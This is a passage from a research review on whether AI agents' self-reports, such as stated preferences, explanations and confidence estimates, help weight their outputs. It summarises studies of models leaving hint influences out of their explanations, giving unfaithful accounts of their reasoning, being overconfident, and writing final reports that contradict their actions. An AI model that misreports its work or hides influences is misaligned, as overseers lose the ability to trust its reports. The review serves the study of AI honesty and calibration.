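|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reported by the original model (control) | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

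The reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights at a correlation of 0.54, and about 55% at 0.74. Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people describing their own choices.

The models were trained to report their weights in a second round of fine-tuning. Each model was trained on the intended weights, not the recovered ones, for half of the characters and then reported on the other half. A model that reported the intended weights perfectly would therefore have scored 0.84 or 0.87, and the trained models came fairly close to that.

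The last two rows of the table cover 100 new characters with new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models were not trained on these preferences, so the test is closer to asking an ordinary agent about its habits. But the preferences were not random, so another model might use common sense to name similar weights if asked what Jean Valjean would want from a cereal. Some of the 0.71 may therefore reflect general knowledge.

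Fine-tuning a model to make certain choices may also teach it to describe them, and Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a simple case of fine-tuning having this effect. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its replies to certain prompts with particular words. Afterwards it was better at answering questions about what its first word would be, although the training included no such questions.

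A developer who only wants accurate reports can leave that question open. The kind of task is a bigger limitation. The models chose between options by adding up five named attributes, and no choice was correct or incorrect. An agent that reviews code probably doesn't follow such a simple rule, and its weights would matter only because some lead to better answers than others.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

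Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested prose explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

A model reads, for example, a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. The researchers then pick another real patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age. Another language model, the observer, predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once after seeing only the original question and answer, and once after also seeing the explanation. The researchers used five observers and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, and the other four covered incomes,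 employees leaving their jobs, responses to bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents.

The measure is normalised simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations therefore reduced the observers' error rate by 9.55 points out of 27.50, which gives an NSG of 34.7%. An NSG of zero means that explanations don't help, and a negative NSG means that they make predictions worse.

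All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models explained themselves poorly, but among the larger ones, size made no consistent difference. Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than Gemma 3 4B, scored 28.4%. For the Qwen models, explanations of about 135 words helped the observers more than reasoning traces (the working a model writes before it answers) of about 722 words.

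Some of the gain reflects the observers' weaknesses, because without explanations they expected the model to change its answer too often. One observer, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 percentage points of accuracy from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern on yes/no questions that need background knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15, and they also helped people. An aggregator, the person or program that combines the agents' answers, may therefore learn less from explanations if it is already good at predicting how models respond.

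#### Explanations from other models

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with an outside model's explanation | Difference in points |
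|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

A model's own explanations helped observers more than outside explanations did in every family, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But outside explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain in observer accuracy, leaving an advantage of roughly one percentage point or less. Observers mostly learned how a capable model would justify the answer, which is the kind of information that Blandfort and Pawar's generic-agent question also captures.

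#### When explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predict the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the frontier models.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the same principle again implied continuing straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in this dilemma.

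Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly struggle to put into words how they use relevant but complicated features. Concealing socially sensitive reasons, which the example might suggest, was not the main pattern across the datasets. When models predicted incomes, misleading explanations were no more common if the two people differed in race, sex or age. When they predicted breast cancer recurrence, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common if the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy.

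Usefulness also varied by subject. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so an observer would have done better to ignore its explanations. Random variation in the answers was not the main cause of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for an observer using its explanations.

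### Influences that models leave out

Those experiments gave models no reason to omit what had influenced their decisions. Another line of research adds an influence that a careful respondent should mention. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) established this method with six kinds of hint. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was also longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate a complete account.

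Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 questions. Some hints gave an authority's opinion, and others revealed information the model should not have had, such as a leaked answer key. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases, so the low figures of 2025 do not hold for all reasoning models. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

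An aggregator may see only the final answer and its justification, which leave out much more than the reasoning trace does. A keyword count found hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their written answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks a similar set of 10,506 cases down by type of hint. When the hint was information that the model should not have used, it appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 62.7% of cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, it appeared in both in 58.8% of cases.

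These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. A keyword can appear in the reasoning without any statement that the hint affected the answer. By keyword count, hints from an authority were acknowledged most often, but when a language model judged the reasoning, they were among the least often acknowledged, at 53.9%. Young notes that three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The gap between reasoning and written answers is too large to be easily explained by the scoring method, but small differences between models mean little.

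Asking a model directly how it reached an answer doesn't reliably reveal what influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning that steered them away from answers they otherwise gave more than 99% of the time, then asked the models about their answers. Qwen3-235B mentioned the inserted reasoning about 71% of the time when it was plausible but 17.9% when it was extreme, and most other models disclosed less. The test is artificial because the models didn't write the inserted text, but the text was in their context and had changed their answers.

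Whether a model discloses an influence can also depend on whether the influence appears helpful or harmful. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The helpful hints are the greater concern for weighting, because an agent that was given the right answer in its prompt appears to have worked it out, and its success is weak evidence that it will answer the next question correctly.

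A model can also give a false account when it has nothing to conceal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is sound, but the model had not used it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made the same kind of mistake when they gave standard reasons for choosing a pair of stockings.

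These results and the positive ones can both be true, because the experiments measure different things. Plunkett and colleagues named five attributes and asked the model only for a weight on each, while the hint experiments count what a model mentions unprompted. Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests rely on models being easy to sway, which is less and less true of new models. Their own method would still work on a model that no hint could sway, but they leave open whether explanations that are useful when a model has no incentive to misreport stay useful when it has one.

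### The dispute over privileged access

A model's explanation of its decision can be accurate even if it relies on no special access to the model. But weighting agents' outputs requires information specific to each agent, so it matters whether a model can accurately report things about itself that others can't work out equally well.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that models can introspect in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict their own replies. For example, they gave a model the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the second letter of the country it would name next. If the model would name Togo, the correct answer is "o". The researchers trained each model on facts about its own behaviour and trained a different model on the same facts, then tested how well both predicted the first model's replies to new kinds of prompt.

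Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training that included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

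The proposed explanation is that the model runs a quick internal simulation of its reply and reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why the method failed on long replies, where models could not predict the main character of a story they would write or how long a response would be. Models also lost their advantage over other models in predicting their own behaviour when the question was whether they would abandon an answer after being asked "Are you sure?", which is much closer to a question about reliability. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

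Naphade and colleagues found that models without any special training generally judged their own behaviour more accurately than other models judged it (p = 0.021). In the four tasks of their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, a model predicts a particular word of its reply, predicts its eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, identifies which of several paraphrased questions produced one of its replies, or guesses a secret word from clues it wrote earlier. The benchmark has only 796 items, and nearly every model scored above 90% on the guessing game, which leaves little room for differences.

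Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that tests of whether a model's statements fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour need a near-copy of the model as a control. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so statements that only reflect what models of its kind tend to do will still fit its own behaviour best, even if it has no access to its internal workings.

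Song and colleagues tested 21 open models on grammar. They measured which of two sentences, differing in one respect, a model gave a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. They compared each model's stated judgements with its own probabilities and with those of every other model, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. Similar models predicted one another better, but once the researchers allowed for similarity, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. Song and colleagues note that a null result from open models does not rule out self-access in others. They also did not train the models to predict themselves, which Binder and colleagues had needed to do to get their effect.

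The same objection applies to Mayne and colleagues' comparison, where every substitute explanation came from a different model family. An explanation from a close relative of GPT-5.2 might have done as well as GPT-5.2's own. This problem would directly affect a panel built from several copies or versions of one model, because their self-reports could be largely interchangeable.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, and the model must represent those states as its own, not merely use them to answer. They re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its internal activity, but a simple classifier given only the input words predicted them just as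 well.

In another experiment, researchers altered a model's internal activity directly and the model detected the change. Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the internal activity alone but put an odd instruction in the prompt, such as telling the model it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these instructions as internal tampering too. The two models seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

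Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's result meets the first condition, but a model can simulate its own reply without representing its internal states. They say Plunkett's experiment has strong controls, but note that the reports may come from stored knowledge. Much of the dispute therefore concerns the second condition, which an aggregator can ignore, because a report that comes from simulation or stored knowledge is as good as any other if it is accurate and specific to the agent. The evidence suggests that models have a small advantage in reporting on themselves on simple tasks, sometimes only after training, and no advantage on the measure closest to reliability. The self-advantage of 0.02 that Blandfort and Pawar reported is consistent with this.

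### What an accurate account of method is worth

An explanation can faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer even when the answer is wrong, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They also cite evidence that people often find models' explanations persuasive when the answer is wrong. An aggregator that rewards convincing explanations could therefore give more weight to agents whose answers are wrong.

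Mayne and colleagues' data show that models can explain their decisions faithfully and still often be wrong. The models rated their confidence as high, medium or low. Explanations raised observers' accuracy in predicting a model's behavior by 11.9 points when its confidence was high and 4.5 points when it was low. Yet the high-confidence answers were correct 57% of the time and the low-confidence ones 68%. Low ratings were rare, and the figures pool 18 models and several tasks, so the reversal may partly reflect which models and tasks produced each rating. Still, on two-option questions, the models with informative explanations were often not much more accurate than random guessing.

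Suppose the company in the payment-software example has records showing that reviews are right 90% of the time when they trace user input and 60% of the time when they don't. If A traced the input, B and C did not, and all three report this truthfully, the correct weights are the same as before (2.20, 0.41 and 0.41), and A decides the outcome.

Suppose that agents trace the input half the time, and that 20% of reports are false whichever method the agent used. An agent that reports tracing is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, so its weight is 1.66. An agent that reports another method is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, so its weight is 0.66. A still outweighs B and C together, by 1.66 to 1.33. If more than about 27% of reports are false, B and C outvote A under the correct weights.

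The success rates in this calculation come from the company's records, and the agents' reports only indicate which rate applies. The reports add information beyond each agent's own track record only if agents change methods between questions, as they may when they have several tools.

An accurate account could also show that agents relied on the same evidence. If B and C both compared the change with the same list of known attacks, the company could give their agreement less weight without knowing how good the method is. But it would need to know everything that influenced each answer. A suggestion in a shared prompt can push several agents to the same answer, and most written answers in the hint experiments did not mention such suggestions.

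## Coding agents estimate whether their work will succeed

An agent's stated confidence is easier to check than its description of its method, especially in programming. A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, and automated tests then show whether the fix works.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark consists of real programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. For each attempt, separate copies of the same model estimated the probability of success. One did so before the work began, seeing only the task and the existing code. Another saw the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. The copies could read and search files but could not run anything,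 including the tests.

These estimates are self-reports in a slightly loose sense, because the copy that reviews a patch has no memory of writing it. If the original agent took a shortcut, it might have been able to report weak points that a fresh copy would miss.

### Estimates before and after the work

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
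| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after the work, with a prompt to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the work, with a prompt to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate in the table is at least 20 points too high. Across all models and prompts, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 0.3.

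The models' estimates after the work had Brier scores of 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude, all worse than the 0.25 for always stating 0.5. Stating each model's success rate for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. None of the estimates in the table, with any prompt, did as well.

Recalibration could correct the averages, but it would help little because the estimates made after the work hardly separated good patches from bad ones. The AUROC intervals (0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude) are wide because even the best model had only 35 successes. They are consistent with no discrimination, but also with a modest and useful amount.

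For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished success from failure slightly better than those made afterward, although the copies that made the earlier estimates had less information. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts a reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, a copy put the chance of success at 45%, because the fix needed the exact name of a setting that was hard to know without outside documentation. A copy that saw the patch found its logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

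The averages also rank the models in the wrong order, because Gemini was the most confident and solved the fewest tasks. A system that gave each task to the model with the highest estimate beforehand would have chosen Gemini almost every time. If the three models stated those averages on a yes-or-no question, their log-odds weights would be 4.60 for Gemini, 0.85 for GPT and 0.58 for Claude. Gemini would outvote the other two combined, as agent B did in the payment-software example.

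In a smaller test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own, to see whether models are overconfident because they favour their own work. GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's, which counts against that explanation.

In the same figures, GPT and Gemini gave their own patches almost equal ratings, but both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, and GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. A panel may therefore rank its agents more accurately by having a single reviewer judge all their work than by comparing the agents' own estimates. The evidence is thin, and it applies only to averages, because neither model could reliably tell good patches from bad ones (the AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.57).

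### Three models make the same wrong prediction

Kaddour and colleagues also checked how often the three models agreed, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right, so all three models were wrong on about 76 of the 100 tasks.

This is largely because the models are overconfident. Gemini predicted success on almost every task, so the models could rarely all predict failure, yet none of them solved more than 35% of the tasks. An aggregator that added up their log-odds weights would count this shared bias three times.

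When given the bug-finding prompt after the work, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. Wrong shared predictions fell from about 76 to 27 per 100 tasks, while right ones rose only from about 11 to 17. The prompt mostly replaced agreement on wrong predictions with disagreement. Some of the change may also come from timing, since the other estimates were made before the work.

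### A prompt to look for bugs

The standard prompt asks a reviewer to estimate whether a patch is correct. The bug-finding prompt tells the reviewer to find problems, such as unusual inputs the patch doesn't handle, before making the estimate. One failed patch added an identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue retrieves. The standard reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the new field through the program, found that a later function would leave it out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

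Calibration improved for every model. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

But when models fail on most tasks, anything that lowers their estimates will improve calibration, even if it adds no information. So Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the prompt lowered estimates for patches that worked and patches that failed.

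| Average fall in the estimate | Patches that worked | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the prompt lowered all estimates about equally. Platt scaling, a simple formula fitted to the outcomes, worked far better, reducing the ECE of GPT's standard estimates to 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, well-calibrated estimates have to stay close to GPT's average success rate, so they are little help in judging any particular patch.

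For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for failed patches than for successful ones, which suggests that searching for bugs produced information about whether a patch worked. However, there were so few tasks that the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

A reviewer can miss a bug because it doesn't recognise it as one. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real code changes that human reviewers had accepted and that later turned out to contain a defect. One changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises a virtual environment, and 23 days later it caused trouble for users of the package manager conda. Eleven models attempted the original tasks and completed 60.7% of them on average, but they completed only 14.8% while also avoiding the defect. When told what the defects were, the models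 fixed 91.2% of them.

Asking the models to think ahead raised Claude Opus 5's share of fully sound solutions by 11.3 percentage points, but prompts of this kind often made models worse at the original task. Popular ready-made instructions for code review did not help. The results also suggest that studies like Kaddour's understate overconfidence, because a patch that passes a benchmark's tests may still be faulty.

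### Confidence during the work

An operator could use an estimate made partway through a task to stop a failing agent, and a panel could use it to move effort elsewhere. Kaddour and colleagues had copies of each model read the record of the work 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through and estimate whether it would succeed. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude's final estimate was 10 points below its actual success rate.

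The agents' confidence fell in both successful and failed attempts, so the drop did not help identify failures. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within 5 points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38). Gemini is a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as it worked.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite drift. They tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than SWE-bench Pro, and asked the working agent itself to estimate its chance of success after every tool call and again once it had finished. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC improved at first because their confidence rose fastest on tasks they went on to solve.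 Then their confidence in the failing attempts caught up, and the AUROC dropped below its starting point.

Most of the OpenAI models got better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail as they worked. Only four of the ten models tested did significantly better at this after finishing the work than after the first tool call. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

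The estimates in the two studies may have drifted in opposite directions because of who made them. Kaddour's observers read another agent's unfinished work and were told to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan's agents judged an approach they had already committed to. If an aggregator compares one agent's estimate of its own progress with an observer's estimate of another agent's progress, the difference could come from these two biases.

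#### The last step is the most informative

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on longer tasks, most of them not programming. Five models with downloadable weights answered two sets of hard web-research questions (BrowseComp and a Chinese counterpart) and a set of expert exam questions. The models could make up to 80 tool calls and stated their confidence at every step.

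Halfway through their attempts, the coding agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones, was at most 0.60 at the halfway point and still below 0.70 when 90% of the work was done. It rose to 0.85 at the last step.

The researchers attribute the jump to changes of direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent stated 70% confidence while it was searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, an approach it soon gave up. Its confidence fell to 55% as it tried other searches, and by the next step it had found the right man. On BrowseComp, 87% of attempts contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. An agent's confidence was almost unrelated to whether it would succeed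 until its last change of direction, after which the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5.

The agents were still overconfident at the end, with an ECE of 0.34, but they were usually more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Flagging answers with final confidence below 0.8 identified 46% of all wrong answers, and 95% of the flagged answers were wrong. A cut-off of 0.9 identified 76% of wrong answers, and 88% of those flagged were wrong. Li and colleagues also found that, for the same number of steps, restarting an agent when its final confidence was low gave more correct answers than interrupting it halfway.

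This is some of the best evidence in favour of stated confidence. Kaddour's reviewers did much worse, but programming itself is not the reason. Li and colleagues also tested three models on command-line tasks, many of which involve code, and the models' confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The researchers think mid-task confidence is more informative on these tasks because commands change files, which makes it harder to switch approach, and agents did switch less often. So Kaddour's finding that doubt during the work is uninformative does not hold for coding agents in general.

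The higher figures at the end may reflect what the agents could check. A command-line agent can run a program and see what happens, and a research agent can compare a candidate answer with every clue in the question, whereas Kaddour's reviewers could only read.

Passing tests doesn't guarantee that an agent's work is correct when the agent wrote the tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages, and 73.8% of the stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden ones. A report that "all my tests pass" is a claim about method and may well be true, but here it was almost no help in deciding how much weight to give the agent's work.

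Li and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for one model at a time, so the 0.85 does not show whether the more confident of two disagreeing agents tends to be right.

### Learning from failure

An agent that has just failed several times has a reason to lower its estimates. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models do this by offering them a series of nine contracts, each for a short programming task. Before accepting or declining a contract, the model stated its chance of success. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

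The models could solve half of the tasks, so accepting or declining every contract earned nothing on average. A model that perfectly predicted its success would have earned 50 cents per contract. The researchers ran all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and by the fifth contract was accepting about half, the right proportion. Its profits rose because it accepted fewer contracts, but its AUROC did not rise, so it was no better at recognising which ones it would fail. Most of the other models that earned more also did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50% after a run of contracts in which it could not do half the tasks.

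The models' decisions were consistent with their stated confidence. With few exceptions, each model accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above a certain level and declined them when it was below. Each was also somewhat averse to risk. This is evidence that the models acted on their estimates, and their poor decisions came from estimates that were too high.

The experiment is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. To make the contracts comparable, the researchers used only tasks that either every model had solved or every model had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could therefore have made perfect choices by judging how hard each task is for language models in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that this kind of general judgement accounts for most of what models can predict about their own accuracy.

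Listing past failures in an agent's prompt works like a rough recalibration of its estimates, and an aggregator that has the list can make that correction itself when weighting outputs. Other research tries to improve discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* computes confidence from the full record of the work.

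### The models of late 2026

Overconfidence is the most consistent of these findings. Apart from Claude's doubts late in Kaddour's tasks, it appeared in every model, on short programs, long repairs and web research. Its size varies between models, which is a bigger problem for weighting than the bias itself. If weaker agents overestimate their chances more, stated confidence makes the gap between them and stronger agents look smaller than it is. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 to 15 points too high, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 to 41 points too high.

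*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) likewise reports that the smallest model was the most overconfident, while the medium and large models were about equal and reasoning made almost no difference. Greater capability does not reliably reduce overconfidence. On 1,140 short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but they found no such trend among GPT or Llama models.

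Kaddour's averages may be out of date. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that reproduces figures from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 solves 80% of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 22% to 35% for the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. Estimates of 61% to 77% would no longer be too high, but that would not mean that the newer model can predict which of its patches will fail. Harder tasks could bring the overconfidence back. On the more difficult set in *Blind Spots*, all the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

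The best evidence on recent models comes from simulated homes rather than programming. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5 models, control an agent on 100 household tasks. The simulation sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop an object. Before, during and after each task, the model listed which requirements it had met or would meet, and stated its confidence that the list was exactly right.

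| Across the eight models | Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.72 to 0.87 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| ECE | 0.14 to 0.55 | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.14 |

All eight models were generally overconfident, but they distinguished successes from failures much better than Kaddour's models did. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, which ranged from waving a hand to chores with several goals, so a model could score well by noticing which tasks were hard. But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was still 0.70 to 0.87 when Yang and colleagues compared a model's forecasts within a single task.

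The remaining errors would be hard for an aggregator to spot. In one case the agent dropped a piece of bread, and the model concluded from the empty hand that it had been eaten, although the bread was lying in view on the floor. After false reports of progress like this one, the models became more confident that they would complete the task, though their confidence rose less than after true reports.

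Anthropic has published figures on a related question, whether its models report truthfully on their completed work. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the share of training episodes in which the model's final report clearly contradicted its actions. In the same set of environments, the share was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. An earlier card described Claude Opus 4.8 as much less likely than any previous model to leave flawed code unreported. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that quotes the June card, reports that 65.2% of coding summaries were dishonest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. The measured rate depends on the test, since Sonnet 4.6 was flagged in only 0.46% of the training episodes, but both rates were lower for the newer models.

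None of these figures measures calibration. A model that sincerely expects a faulty patch to work makes no false statement about what it did, so the tests behind them would not flag it. The September card has sections on factual errors and on lying about completed work, but none on whether the model's estimates of success match its results. An aggregator therefore has better reason to believe a recent Claude model's report that it ran the tests than to weight its patch by its stated 90% confidence.

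## Agents state their general limits and blind spots

An agent's list of its weaknesses applies to everything it will do, whereas a stated confidence of 90% applies to one piece of work. An aggregator could therefore read the list once and lower the agent's weight whenever a listed kind of task comes up.

That works only if the agent fails more often on the tasks it lists than on other tasks, and more often than other agents do on those same tasks. In the payment-software example, agent B listed rare programming languages as a weakness. That may be accurate, but it is no reason to prefer A and C if they do just as badly in those languages. A direct test would collect each agent's list in advance, sort its later errors by kind, and check whether its own list predicts them better than another agent's list would. None of the studies cited here does this, though several test part of it.

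### Forecasters that look for their own mistakes

Forecasters never have all the information, so they have good reason to ask how they might be wrong. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compares how much different agents do this. It comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. The paper's benchmark has 1,417 questions about events in late 2025, such as court cases and elections, and stored web pages from before the outcomes. An agent searches the pages, states a probability and writes a rationale.

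For 1,367 of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro read each rationale and ranked ten habits of good forecasters by how prominent they were. The habits come from Philip Tetlock's research on human forecasters. One is the pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. The table shows how often each of three habits ranked in a rationale's top three, along with each agent's Brier score (lower is better).

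| Agent | Brier score | Pre-mortem | Other perspectives | Search for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's best forecaster | 0.119 | 37.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 4.3% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 97.4% |

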